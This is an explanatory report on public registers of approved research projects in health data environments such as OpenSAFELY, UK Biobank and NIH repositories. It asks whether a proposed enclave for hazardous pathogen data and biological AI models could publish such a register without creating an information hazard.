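# Public registers of approved research projects and information hazards in biological AI enclaves

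## What are public project registers, and what is a biological AI enclave?

Many health services and research programmes that hold records on millions of people no longer send copies to researchers. Instead, they run a trusted research environment (TRE), a secure computing environment where approved researchers analyse sensitive data without taking it away. They often also keep a public register, a published list of the projects they have approved, which usually gives the organisation, the purpose, the data used and the date.

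Some biosecurity researchers now want to restrict access to certain pathogen data in the same way, because an AI model trained on those data might help someone make a virus more dangerous. A biological AI enclave is a TRE that holds hazardous pathogen data or biological AI models, and its operators restrict access to prevent misuse as well as to protect privacy. It is unclear whether an enclave could safely keep a public register, because a list of who studies which dangerous property could help someone who intends harm.

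### How a trusted research environment works

A project begins with an application in which the researcher sets out a question and the data needed to answer it. The researcher and an institution usually also sign a contract that limits what they may do with the data.

Data holders differ in whether they approve each request or the user. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps human genetic data in a repository called dbGaP, where a committee of federal employees reviews every request, including separate requests from the same investigator. NIH's All of Us Research Program, which gathers health and genetic data from volunteers, vets the user instead. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) explains that the user's institution first signs an agreement taking responsibility for the user's actions (1,038 institutions had done so by December 2024). The user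 takes courses, passes an examination and accepts a code of conduct. The user requests access only once, but must open a new workspace and write a public description of the work for every new study.

The researcher then analyzes the data inside the enclave, typically on an isolated machine that has no inbound internet connection and allows only software the operator has approved. All of Us lets users explore the data in ordinary programming languages but doesn't let them take individual-level records out. OpenSAFELY, a platform for National Health Service records in England, is stricter. Researchers send their code to the platform and never have to see the records, as Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University explained in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*.

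Someone checks every output before it leaves the environment. In a health TRE, the checker looks for results that could identify a person. For example, the checker may release a table of average blood pressure by age group, but not one with a row for the only 97-year-old in a village.

Operators commonly organise these controls under the Five Safes, a framework for judging data access by people, projects, settings, data and outputs. The criteria are whether the researcher is trained and accountable, whether the project is a proper use of the data, whether the computing environment prevents copying, whether the data holder has cut the data down to what the project needs, and whether the results reveal sensitive information.

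The people whose records are held inside cannot see any of these steps. A public register lets them, and anyone acting for them, look up who is using the data and for what purpose. Some TREs also publish a job log, which records each analysis run inside.

### Why pathogen data might go into one

The worry is more about specialised biological models than ordinary chatbots. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) describes the data at issue as linking a virus's genes to its real-world behaviour, such as how easily it spreads. A model trained on enough of this data might learn to predict or design changes that make a virus more dangerous.

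Controlling the models themselves is difficult because many are already open, and anyone can download an open model and train it further. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites an analysis of 57 leading AI-enabled biological tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) argues that biological data are a better point of control than computing power or code, because producing the data takes money and laboratory skill, while computing power and code are easy to obtain. Controls have to be in place before a dataset is released, since the data holder usually can't get it back afterward.

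A TRE suits this purpose because it doesn't shut out legitimate researchers, who might need the same data to work on vaccines. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a few changes to the health model. The output check would look for dangerous sequences, laboratory protocols and advice on optimisation as well as private information. Researchers could train AI models inside the environment, but could not take the raw weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out if the training data were highly hazardous. The environment would also need far more computing power than a health TRE normally has.

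That last change is a real gap because, as the paper concedes, existing TREs have proved themselves on work other than large AI training runs. All of Us doesn't let users train external models on its data or take out models they have built inside, for fear of losing control of the data. The National Academies concluded that it may therefore be a poor template for governing AI training data, but thought it a fair demonstration that an operator can keep a whole workflow, from data to finished tool, in one enclosed space.

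### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

Most biological data would stay outside enclaves. Bloomfield and colleagues sort data by Biosecurity Data Level (BDL), a proposed scale from 0 to 4 that ranks pathogen data by how much they could help an AI model gain dangerous capabilities. The name resembles laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are otherwise unrelated.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access control | In a TRE? |
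|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of concern; the vast majority of biological data | None | No |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | No |
| BDL-2 | Traits of virus families that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Identity accreditation | No |
| BDL-3 | Traits of virus families likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Use approval | Yes |
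| BDL-4 | Traits of variants made worse than the known natural forms, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Pre-screening | Yes |

Managed access means giving a tool or dataset only to users who meet set conditions, with stricter conditions at higher risk. At BDL-1, it includes audit logs, download limits and a record of the user's stated intent. Identity accreditation adds physical security keys and a check on who the user is. At BDL-3, someone must approve the particular use, and the work moves into a TRE. BDL-4 adds pre-screening, which is not defined further, and measures such as facial recognition.

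The step from BDL-2 to BDL-3 matters most for registers because, under this scheme, projects need approval only from BDL-3 up. Every project on an enclave's register of approved projects would therefore involve data from the top two levels, and there would be no harmless majority of entries to hide the sensitive ones.

Under the proposal, an independent Pathogen Data Board would write the detailed rules, with guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. The rules would bind private laboratories as well as government grantees. Restrictions would be lifted for any pathogen causing a significant ongoing outbreak, when fast sharing matters more.

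### How strong the evidence is

Much of the evidence comes from two models. ESM3, which generates proteins, did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. Evo 2 is a model of genomes. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans) out of its training data, and it predicted the fitness of viruses that infect humans poorly.

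In an experiment that ran in the opposite direction, a team including several of the BDL authors trained the finished Evo 2 further on sequences from human-infecting viruses. The model got better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen, and at one prediction task of direct security concern. Chan and colleagues put the number of viruses at 110 and call the ability gained on that task modest. They conclude that developers cannot rely on filtering alone. The experiment also supports the BDL authors' starting point, because the added data produced the improvement.

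But all of these results are about sequences, which belong in BDL-1. An enclave would mostly hold functional data, meaning measurements of what a virus does, linked to the sequence responsible. The case for restricting access to these data assumes that cells and whole organisms are too complex and noisy for a model to work out a virus's behaviour from its genome alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences only, and that the framework would need revision if models could generalise well enough from such data. They present the levels as "a vocabulary and set of hypotheses" for others to test.

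The framework also covers only newly created data. Sequence databases such as GenBank are mostly open, and the proposal would not close them.

The National Academies had raised a broader objection in 2025. Because it is hard to tell which features of the training data lead a neural network to a given prediction, nobody can pick out in advance the data points whose removal would block a risky prediction but spare a related, useful one. For example, developers might want to block the prediction that a change makes a virus more virulent but keep the prediction that a virus used to carry a vaccine is harmless. The remaining option is to remove large bodies of data, which the Academies judged impractical and more likely to hinder research, because the best models draw on all the data available.

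The BDL proposal partly answers this concern because it wouldn't delete any data. Vetted researchers could still train on the restricted data inside a TRE, and the restricted band would be narrow. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, estimated it at 1% of biological data. The Academies' point about picking out the risky data still stands, though. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 removed whole categories of virus, which is the blunt method the Academies had in mind. Neither result shows that withholding a small amount of functional data would weaken a model in the same way.

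### Whether anyone has built one

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a biological AI enclave in operation. One could still exist, since a classified enclave would leave no public sign.

In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report from August, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) found no US federal framework for judging the dual-use risks of biological training data, that is, the risk that data collected for good purposes also serve bad ones. They recommend that NIH extend dbGaP's tiered access to more of the datasets used in AI training, and that agencies create faster routes for accredited researchers. In May, Judd (2026) was still arguing for a managed access framework in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*.

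Britain has made more progress on funding than on data. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) implementation report, published in July, records new guidance for organisations that hold genomic data. In it, the government promises only to scope options for legislation on the dual-use risks of AI-enabled biology. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a non-profit laboratory with £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies will give the lab trusted access to their models. The announcement does not mention a secure environment for pathogen data.

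The closest thing to a planned enclave is an AI platform from CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development. Carter and Olsen's *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine* describes a platform that will bring together data and tools for vaccine design, with stricter checks on users who want the riskier ones. It says that technical development is "just beginning". At a workshop on the platform in Nairobi in March 2026, participants, including some who would use such a system, said that the bodies overseeing decisions about trusted users must be transparent and representative.

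### Where the register and the enclave conflict

An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Hazardous pathogen data carry this risk, which is the reason to restrict access to them. A register entry contains no pathogen data, but it is also true information, and it might do harm through what it reveals or merely by showing readers where to look.

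An invented entry in a health register might read "Northfield University; study of whether a blood-pressure drug reduces hospital admissions in people over 70; family doctors' records; approved 3 March." An invented enclave entry in the same form might read "Northfield University; model to predict property P in virus family F; BDL-4 data; approved 3 March." Patients can learn from the health entry who is using data about them. Anyone who reads the enclave entry can learn which group is working on which dangerous property of which viruses, and that somebody has data on it worth training a model with.

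An enclave's register would also have a different audience. Pannu said in the podcast interview that medical privacy rules protect the individual patient, whereas with a pathogen "the globe is your patient", and society has weaker means of protecting itself. Nobody could use an enclave's register to find out what was happening to their own records, because the data would not be about them. But everyone would bear the consequences if an approved project went wrong, which gives everyone some claim to know what the enclave approves. Any page that gave the public this information could also be read by the people the enclave exists to keep out.

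*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post on a companion article that Bloomfield and colleagues published in *Science*, names All of Us and OpenSAFELY as the models for tiered access to pathogen data. All of Us requires a public description of every study, so an enclave that copied its design in full would require one too. Bloomfield and colleagues mention in passing that some TREs keep public job logs, but they don't say whether an enclave should.

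## What do health data environments publish about approved projects?

Health registers differ widely in what they publish about approved projects. China Kadoorie Biobank, a large Chinese health study, publishes each project's title and the institution receiving the data. OpenSAFELY publishes the researcher's name, the analysis code and the time each analysis started, to the second. Britain's written standard for registers lets data holders keep some projects out of public view.

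### The 2022 standard

The standard appears in the UK Health Data Research Alliance's *Improving transparency in the use of health data for research* (2022). The Alliance is a group of organisations that hold health data, including NHS trusts, biobanks and medical charities. When it reviewed UK practice, it found that almost half of the data holders had no public register at all. It makes five recommendations:

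1. Every organisation that holds data for research should publish and promote a register of the projects it approves.
2. It should update the register in close to real time, straight from the application forms. Until it can do so, the register should run no more than three months behind approvals.
3. It should publish the register both as a readable web page and as a file that computers can process.
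4. It should use the same fields as everyone else, arranged by the Five Safes.
5. Data holders, researchers and funders should add links to findings and other outputs as these appear.

In a survey on the draft, 93% of the 60 respondents supported all five. People who answer a survey about data registers probably care about them already, so this is weak evidence of what the wider public wants.

The Alliance sets a minimum of seven fields. The right-hand column below fills them in for the invented blood-pressure study at Northfield University.

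| Part of the Five Safes | Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| People | Lead organisation | Northfield University |
| Projects | Title | Blood-pressure treatment and hospital admission after 70 |
| Projects | Lay summary | We will compare hospital admissions among older people who did and did not take the drug |
| Projects | Public benefit statement | Doctors could choose treatments that keep more older people out of hospital |
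| Projects | Latest approval date | 3 March |
| Data | Datasets | Family doctors' records; hospital admissions |
| Setting | Access type | TRE |

The last field shows whether researchers work inside a TRE or receive a copy of the data. The minimum set of fields includes neither people's names nor outputs. But the lay summary still reveals a lot, because it should describe the problem, objectives and expected outcomes in plain language.

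The full version has 33 fields. The additional fields include the names of the principal investigator and everyone else authorised to use the data, the funders, the start and end dates, and any plan to link the data to other datasets. Another records whether the lead researcher is accredited under the Digital Economy Act 2017. For an enclave, the most awkward of these would be the technical summary, which describes the research for a specialist reader, and the link to outputs, "including code used". The Alliance expects all its members to publish the seven minimum fields and encourages those with the resources to publish the rest.

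The standard only requires data holders to list research by external organisations, though the Alliance encourages them to list their own staff's projects too. Leaving those projects out could matter more in an enclave than in a hospital trust, because the enclave operator's own scientists might do some of the most sensitive work.

### The exception for private entries

The Alliance deals with secrecy under its second recommendation, on timing, because secrecy came up in its consultation as a cause of delay. Some data holders published late because their application forms had not asked for everything the register needed, so the Alliance chose minimum fields that an ordinary application already covers. The other reason for delay was to protect "the privacy of the research team and/or nature of the project", and the Alliance wrote an exception for this.

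A data holder may delay an entry or keep it private in legitimate cases, provided this remains "the exception, not the rule". The Alliance's only example is a request agreed under a non-disclosure agreement. It encourages data holders to disclose the number and type of organisations covered by the exception. It also wants lay representatives, as far as possible, to review whether decisions to delay publication are reasonable.

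These safeguards are fairly loose. A data holder that withheld ten entries from one drug company and two from a university could follow the Alliance's advice by announcing only that the exception covered one company and one university. Readers would not learn how many projects were withheld or that the company ran most of them. The data holder could also announce nothing, since the Alliance only encourages disclosure. The advice on lay review mentions decisions to delay an entry but does not make clear whether anyone should review decisions to withhold one permanently. Delayed entries have no publication deadline.

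The Alliance seems to have had commercial and academic rivalry in mind, since it mentions the competitive nature of research but does not discuss the possibility that a reader might use an entry to cause harm. The phrase "nature of the project" is still broad enough to cover a hazardous pathogen study. But the exception applies to whole entries, which a data holder can publish, postpone or hide. The Alliance does not consider publishing an entry with a vaguer title or without the dataset name, which an enclave could also do.

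### OpenSAFELY's entries, code and job log

OpenSAFELY publishes more about approved projects than any other environment compared here. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford runs the platform with NHS England, which controls the data. The institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024) reports that the platform holds 58 million patient records.

OpenSAFELY's *Projects* lists approved projects, numbered up to 205, with each one's title, organisation and type. Patients can use the project numbers to work out whether an opt-out protected them. NHS England approved projects 1 to 155 under emergency pandemic powers, when researchers could use the records of people who had asked their GP surgery not to share them. Later projects must respect that opt-out.

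Each project also has a fuller entry. OpenSAFELY's *Exercise Pegasus*, a UK Health Security Agency project for a national pandemic exercise, has the same kind of entry as a study of antibiotic prescribing. The entry names the study lead, dates the approval to 12 May 2025 and links to the code. Three paragraphs explain that the agency will use GP records to estimate how many people have conditions such as diabetes, where in the country they are, and how these conditions affected survival during the COVID-19 pandemic.

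OpenSAFELY's *GitHub repositories* sets out a separate rule for code. A project's code is public from the start unless the researcher asks for privacy. OpenSAFELY can then hide it for 12 months, and the researcher can apply for another 12. OpenSAFELY's stated reason is that many people would find writing code in the open a little like drafting a paper in public. Code must become public once it forms part of a publication. If the researchers never publish, OpenSAFELY still expects the code to become public within 12 months of its first run.

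OpenSAFELY can be this open because its researchers write their code using dummy data, so they cannot copy a real record into the code by mistake. This protects only patient privacy. A reader might still learn something useful from code for training a model to predict a dangerous viral trait, even if its author had never seen the real data.

OpenSAFELY's *Event log* reveals more than its project list. It lists every request to run code, with the user's name, the organisation, the project, the start time and whether the run succeeded. It is also current or nearly current. In September 2025, it showed a University of Bristol analysis still running, with 836 of its 896 jobs done.

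That month it also showed a researcher at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine starting four runs in about 30 hours, three of which failed. The project's title mentions only COVID-19 treatments for hospitalised patients, but the log also displays the name of the researcher's workspace, which included two drug names. Anyone reading the log could learn which treatments the researcher was working on and that the researcher was having trouble with the code. An enclave that writes its register entries carefully could still disclose details through labels that researchers choose for convenience.

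OpenSAFELY is much stricter about results. Under its *Publication of results policy*, two members of the Bennett Institute review each paper or presentation, and the Department of Health and Social Care must then approve it before release. The public can therefore see that an analysis has run months before researchers are allowed to release the findings.

Some information comes out even earlier. OpenSAFELY handled only COVID-19 questions until February 2026, when the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026) invited applications on other subjects and explained that NHS England would decide which to approve. An advisory group that includes a GP representative also considers applications, and its minutes are public. NHS England's *PAG minutes 11 August 2026* (2026) gives the full title of a study of a bowel cancer test, names the University of Nottingham as the applicant, and records that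 the group supported the application. Such minutes disclose what people want to study as well as what they have permission to study, so an enclave would have to decide what to publish from its committee papers as well as from its register.

### UK Biobank's list and its gaps

UK Biobank holds genetic and health data on half a million volunteers. According to its June oversight report (UK Biobank, 2026), it puts a summary of every project on its website along with the resulting publication. Readers can search active projects back to 2012 by disease or year of approval.

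The privacy group medConfidential supports OpenSAFELY but has criticised UK Biobank since 2023. Its *The consolidated list of unanswered questions for UK Biobank* (2026) describes UK Biobank's entries as giving a title, date, institution, status, lead investigator and description. By that account, UK Biobank names the lead investigator, which the Alliance's minimum does not require, but omits the datasets and access type, which the minimum does require.

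The access type would have been useful to readers. UK Biobank let researchers download data until 2024, when it began moving them onto its own analysis platform. Its oversight report estimates that about 1,500 institutions were allowed to download data before the change, and that about 700 have failed to confirm that they deleted it. If medConfidential's description is right, a volunteer looking up a project could not tell whether the researchers had downloaded the data.

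medConfidential also alleges that UK Biobank stopped adding new projects to the list in July 2024 and did not resume until some time in mid-2025, while it went on approving them. The allegation comes from medConfidential alone. If it is correct, the list fell up to a year behind, four times the lag that the Alliance allows.

Copying OpenSAFELY's openness about code without its technical design risks exposing participants' data. Journals commonly require researchers to publish their analysis code, and UK Biobank reports that researchers have accidentally included participants' data when posting code on public sites. This happened because they had the data on their own machines.

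UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* still encourages openness, but since 30 April 2026 researchers have had to check new code with an audit tool before posting it on GitHub. They must also tell UK Biobank about any public code accounts they hold. Checking has to come first because others can copy a file as soon as it is public. OpenSAFELY warns its users that a deleted file stays in a repository's history.

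UK Biobank's list is unlikely to grow for now. UK Biobank closed its platform after participants' data appeared for sale on a Chinese website in April 2026, and it is not accepting new project applications. It aims to reopen in late 2026.

### American rules

In the United States, NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) requires its repositories to publish, from 25 February 2026, a summary of each approved use, the project dates, and the names of the users and their institutions. They must also publish the total number of approved requests and, if they collect one, a list of resulting publications. The rule applies where federal employees review each request in advance, as they do at dbGaP.

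Unlike the Alliance, NIH does not require a statement of public benefit, but it does require names. The section on publication has no exception for sensitive projects and no equivalent of the Alliance's private entries. Operators prove compliance by submitting screenshots of the public information. An operator that cannot meet the standards on time has to shut off access to the data, move the data to a compliant repository, or ask NIH to lift the controls on them.

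The guidebook also requires repositories to keep activity logs that include each user's name and network address, the study concerned and the amount of data transferred. Federal agencies must keep these logs for 30 months. Repositories hand the logs over when NIH investigates an incident, but the logging rule doesn't require them to be published. OpenSAFELY publishes much the same kind of record on its website.

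All of Us may fall outside the guidebook's definition because it approves users, not individual requests. The public study descriptions it requires therefore differ slightly from ordinary register entries. They describe what approved users have chosen to study, and they may be the first account of a study that anyone outside the research team sees.

### Names and delays compared

The Health Data Research Gateway is a website where many UK data holders post entries in a format close to the Alliance's. On 19 November 2026 it had 2,605 entries. One of the data holders is Our Future Health, a British programme that aims to recruit up to five million people. It had 81 live studies in August, according to its *2 new studies approved to start work with our data* (2026). It lists new approvals on the Gateway and also announces them as news each month.

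The time between approving a project and posting it can vary widely. On 18 November, Our Future Health posted a liver disease project it had approved two days earlier and a project on physical activity and health it had approved on 24 July. The second was posted 117 days after approval, past the Alliance's three-month limit. Both entries give 16 November as the start date, so Our Future Health may wait to post a project until it is about to begin.

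Both entries give the applicant's name and a lay summary of several paragraphs, but the technical summary and the funders are blank. The technical summary is probably the most hazardous field for an enclave to fill in, and here a health data holder has left it empty without any security reason.

Other registers publish projects after a delay. IDHea, an organisation that gives researchers access to health data, says in its *Transparent policies and procedures* that approved requests will appear 90 to 180 days after approval and the start of the project. A short analysis could therefore finish before the public hears of it. IDHea gives no reason for the delay.

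Scotland's Public Benefit and Privacy Panel publishes its approvals in batches. Its September list (HSC-PBPP, 2026) covers decisions up to the end of July and shows who made each decision and how long it took. The decision on a heart-scan trial at the University of Edinburgh took 19 days. The public can use figures like these to judge the panel as well as the researchers, and the figures reveal nothing about the science.

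| Register | Who is named | What it shows about the work | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSAFELY | Study lead; anyone who runs a job | Lay summary, code, job log | Jobs while they run; code from the start, or after a private period |
| UK Biobank, as medConfidential describes it | Lead investigator | Title and description | No fixed time given; medConfidential alleges a gap of up to a year |
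| NIH repositories | All users | Summary of use, project dates | No deadline in the rule |
| Health Data Research Gateway (two Our Future Health entries) | Applicant | Lay summary, benefit, datasets | 2 and 117 days after approval |
| IDHea | Principal investigator | Title, project type, datasets | 90 to 180 days after approval and project start |
| HSC-PBPP | Applicant | Title, lay summary, time to decision | In batches |
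| China Kadoorie Biobank | Nobody | Title | No time given |

Most of these registers name an individual, though the Alliance's minimum does not require it. Naming the researcher does little harm for a health project, since they will usually publish under the same name later. Delays in posting entries are also common and mostly unexplained. An enclave that posted its entries six months late would be no slower than IDHea, but it would need to justify the delay.

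### Voluntary practice and binding duties

Much of this openness is voluntary. OpenSAFELY publishes its code to follow its own principles. The Alliance's members sign a letter of intent promising to publish a register of active projects and even of new requests. The 2022 standard gave data holders three months to assess themselves and six to complete a first round of improvements, but the Alliance set no penalty for missing either deadline.

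The Alliance states that national bodies have a legal obligation to publish this information. It cites no statute, so the claim is hard to check or to extend to other kinds of data holder. It also points out that research databases must publish a minimum set of details as a condition of ethical approval. An ethics committee sets that condition, however, and could set different ones for a different kind of project.

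The NHS keeps a register of the data it releases, which medConfidential's *NHS Digital Data Release Register* reformats for easier reading. For each release, it shows the legal basis and whether the NHS applied patients' opt-outs. For UK Biobank, it lists consent and sections of the Health and Social Care Act 2012. Those provisions explain why UK Biobank could receive the files, but listing them is not evidence that they also require anyone to publish the register.

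NIH's rule is the firmest duty described here, though it is an agency's condition and applies only to repositories that NIH runs or supports. It could apply more widely than NIH intended. The guidebook defines a covered repository as one that has NIH support, stores research data long term, reviews requests in advance and uses federal reviewers. None of these criteria mentions human data, although other parts of the guidebook assume that the data come from research participants. Read literally, the definition would include an NIH-funded enclave for pathogen data that sent requests to federal reviewers, and the enclave would have to publish the name of every user and a summary of every approved use.

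## Do public registers build trust or expose misuse?

Supporters of public registers usually claim that people trust a data holder more when it publishes what it approves, and that outsiders can use the list to catch misuse. These effects can work against each other, since a journalist who finds an unpopular project on a register may well lower trust in the organisation that published it. There is fairly good evidence that registers help outsiders challenge data uses, but nobody seems to have shown that they raise trust.

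### How the NHS came to publish a register

In January 2014, NHS England launched care.data, a programme to combine patients' GP records with hospital and social care records in a central database. According to medConfidential, the programme came into conflict with doctors, patients and Parliament. NHS England paused it in February and scrapped it in 2016, without having extracted any GP records. *The power and promise of transparency* (Laverty, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports that several researchers have since blamed the collapse on worries about how the data might be used.

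The public had also learned that the NHS Information Centre had released data to a body of actuaries. This was a problem for its successor, the Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC), which would have run the database. At the start of April 2014, the HSCIC published a list of its own data releases. According to Digital Health's *HSCIC publishes data audit* (2014), the HSCIC had approved 459 releases to 160 organisations, 56 of them commercial, in the last nine months of 2013.

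In June, *Review of data releases by the NHS Information Centre* (Partridge, 2014) reported on the predecessor's releases. Auditors from PricewaterhouseCoopers examined 3,059 releases made between 2005 and 2013, all of which carried some risk of identifying people. Universities received 879 of them and private companies 588. For two releases, nobody could establish who had received the data. The auditors also sampled releases by a contractor that had handled hospital data until 2009, and could not confirm that the proper committee had approved any of them.

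Partridge recommended that the HSCIC publish all its decisions and the details of every release, including its purpose, so that there would be "no surprises" for the public in how the NHS uses information. Partridge also noted that no patient had ever complained of a breach of confidentiality by the Information Centre, but this is weak reassurance because patients could hardly complain about releases they had never heard of.

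Rebuilding trust was an aim from the start. Partridge told the Commons Health Committee that the report would, with luck, be a first step towards it. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records*, the HSCIC continued to publish the register every quarter, listing the recipient, type of data, legal basis and purpose of each release. In 2021, its successor, NHS Digital, turned the register into an interactive tool meant to be easier to use and presented the change as an improvement in transparency (NHS Digital, 2021).

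### Whether registers raise trust

Much of the evidence that public registers build trust measures whether people like the idea of a register. For example, the UK Health Data Research Alliance's 2021 consultation reported 93% support for its proposals, a figure that combines people who were "very" and "somewhat" supportive. The Alliance also gathered 54 responses from focus groups with patient and public panels. But the consultation was about a proposed standard, and it did not report how much anyone trusted a data holder before and after reading its register.

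In *Analysis of Data Use Registers published by health data custodians*, Karrar, Khan and colleagues searched the websites of 53 UK data holders over two weeks in May 2021 and found 28 registers. They judged 71% of the registers relatively easy to find, but only 43% had a search function. These figures indicate how easily the public could have found and used the registers at the time, but do not show whether anyone used them.

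Figures on readership would help a lot here, but there don't seem to be any. When the Alliance began to track its new standard, it planned to ask data holders each quarter what they had published. Karrar (2022), in *How can we support adoption of the data use register standard?*, reported that 13 data holders were represented on the shared Gateway register by then, which is a count of publishers rather than readers. If only a few campaigners and journalists read the entries, reading them cannot do much for the general public's trust.

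Some later work does claim an effect on trust. *Co-development and Adoption of Transparency in Data Access Standards*, by Bellavia, Holcroft and colleagues, describes 19 projects that the Alliance funded to put a wider set of transparency standards into practice. It reports that the projects "enhanced public trust through inclusive decision-making", but the abstract gives no measurement of trust. The paper also attributes the claimed gain to involving the public in decisions rather than to publishing a list of them.

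Experiments on government transparency measure trust directly. *Latent transparency and trust in government* (2020) reports two survey experiments based on the idea that people might value being able to look up government information, even if they react badly to what they find. Some American adults were told about the Freedom of Information Act or about open government data, then compared with a control group. Awareness of the act's rights and requirements made little difference to trust in government agencies, and may have lowered it slightly.

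This is the nearest equivalent to a register that people know about but never open. The comparison is loose because the participants were judging government agencies in general, and a short passage in a survey may be too weak to shift a settled opinion. Porumbescu, Meijer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2022) reviewed the wider research and likewise concluded that transparency doesn't necessarily increase trust in government. They argue that its effect depends on the institution, the organisation and the individual.

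Citizens' juries give a better idea of what people want to know. In spring 2021, three online juries examined three schemes for sharing health data during the pandemic, while Laverty and colleagues took notes on the small-group discussions. Jurors expected transparency to let them see which organisations were involved, but this was difficult because so many organisations now handle health data. They also cared about the political justification for collecting more data. The government's appeals to the greater good made it hard for people to express concerns, which led to cynicism. A register would meet only part of this demand, because it lists projects but doesn't explain why the data were collected.

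UK Biobank has some evidence of how participants react to learning of a use they dislike. Its oversight report records 31 withdrawals after press coverage of insurers' access to the data, and 166 after coverage of access by researchers in China. Another 158 participants had withdrawn by 22 May 2026, after data appeared for sale on a Chinese website. These are tiny fractions of the about 425,000 participants UK Biobank can contact, although people can lose trust in a study without leaving it.

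The insurance projects had summaries on UK Biobank's website, but those 31 people withdrew after newspapers wrote about the projects, so the summaries had probably not brought them to their attention. After the sale listings, the oversight committee concluded that the timing of UK Biobank's messages was the main cause of participants' dissatisfaction. Those who heard the news from the media first had what the committee calls a "trust shock", and the tone of their responses improved after UK Biobank contacted them directly. This was a data breach, not a routine approval, but it suggests that writing to participants can do more for trust than publishing a web page. An enclave holding pathogen data could not do this because it would have no participants.

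### Data uses that outsiders challenged

In one of the clearest successes, a few totals in Partridge's review drew public attention to an NHS office in Southport that traced people for the police, the courts and immigration officials. These bodies made 28,744 requests between 2008 and 2013, and the office completed at least 10,647 traces. Where records survived, 59% of the successful traces were for the UK Border Agency. The office passed on no clinical information, but it could disclose the area where a person had registered with a GP.

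Partridge recommended adding the number of requests to the HSCIC's register. According to medConfidential, the new registers showed that the Home Office was by far the largest user of the tracing service. The Commons Health Committee held a critical inquiry in early 2018, and in May the government suspended its agreement with the Home Office and limited tracing to serious crime. The register was not the only cause, because the Windrush scandal, over the government's wrongful treatment of long-settled Caribbean migrants, was growing at the time. The figures that helped campaigners were counts of requests by each agency, which identified nobody.

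In a second case from the same period, release registers showed the NHS Information Centre selling data to insurers, according to medConfidential. The sales turned out to be lawful, but they were part of the reason Parliament tightened the rules in the Care Act 2014. Partridge found four agreements still running with three reinsurance companies, and had the HSCIC ask the companies to delete the data before the new law took effect. The HSCIC's April register cannot have started the controversy, because MPs had already raised concerns in February.

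In another case, in January 2017, medConfidential noticed that a company called SVM Pharma had a pending application for NHS data. Some of its directors had previously run a company that they put into liquidation after the HSCIC investigated it, and they were now asking for exactly the same data. medConfidential tweeted about this, a member of the group that advised on data access saw the tweets, and NHS Digital declined the application. medConfidential calls its discovery "entirely coincidental". A register that listed only approved projects would have revealed the application only after approval.

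The best-known UK Biobank case began in November 2023, when *Health data donated for medical research shared with insurance firms* (Das, *Observer*) reported that UK Biobank had given insurance consultancy and technology firms access to its data several times between 2020 and 2023. One of them, ReMark International, wanted to develop an algorithm to predict disease and death from hospital records and smartwatch data. UK Biobank had approved its application 11 months earlier.

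The published summaries helped Das work out what kind of data the companies had received, and suggested that it included records of individual participants' diseases and lifestyles, with names removed. But UK Biobank did not routinely publish exactly which data it had shared, and declined to say. The story also depended on an old page of UK Biobank's website, online until February 2006, where it promised that insurance companies would not get even anonymised data. Someone reading only the register would not have seen that promise, and the project would have looked like an ordinary commercial one.

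UK Biobank rejected the charge of misuse, arguing that the promise predated formal recruitment and that volunteers had consented to health research by private companies. Digital Health's *UK Biobank denies sharing health data without volunteers’ knowledge* quotes its chief executive, Rory Collins, calling the article "extremely misleading". But in January 2025 UK Biobank stopped approving applications from insurance companies, after taking advice from its ethics committee and a group of participants.

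In all four cases, the data holder had authorised the use or was considering it. Outsiders used what it published to argue against the use or for changing the rules. medConfidential is describing its own campaigns and may overstate what they achieved, but Partridge's report confirms the reinsurance agreements and the tracing figures.

Registers also let outsiders add up releases that look unremarkable one at a time. By medConfidential's count, NHS England's register shows 2,128 releases of personal data in August 2026, and the NHS respected patients' opt-outs in 27% of them. NHS England publishes a reason for each release, which let medConfidential count 1,551 where the stated reason for not applying the opt-out is that no confidential data were involved. medConfidential disagrees because it thinks hospital records without names can still identify people.

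### Misuse that registers did not show

Poor entries explain some of the failures. Of the 28 registers Karrar and colleagues found, only 46% mentioned the datasets involved and about a third explained the public benefit. Many lay summaries contained technical language, and 19 registers did not state how often the data holder updated them. The national register had gaps as well. In *2014 Parliamentary Question to the Department of Health*, Leslie asked how the HSCIC ensured its registers were complete. The minister, Daniel Poulter, answered that the HSCIC would keep reviewing them and correct any genuine omissions.

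The larger problem, which fuller entries would not have solved, is that a register lists what a data holder has permitted, not what researchers then do. The table gives four examples from Partridge, medConfidential and UK Biobank.

| What went wrong | Who found it | What a register entry could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Nine medical studies received death records without a required legal approval | Auditors working for Partridge, 2014 | A medical study with a reasonable purpose |
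| Health IQ, a data company, held and processed NHS data outside the UK | NHS Digital's auditors, 2016 | The agreed terms, but not where the company kept the data |
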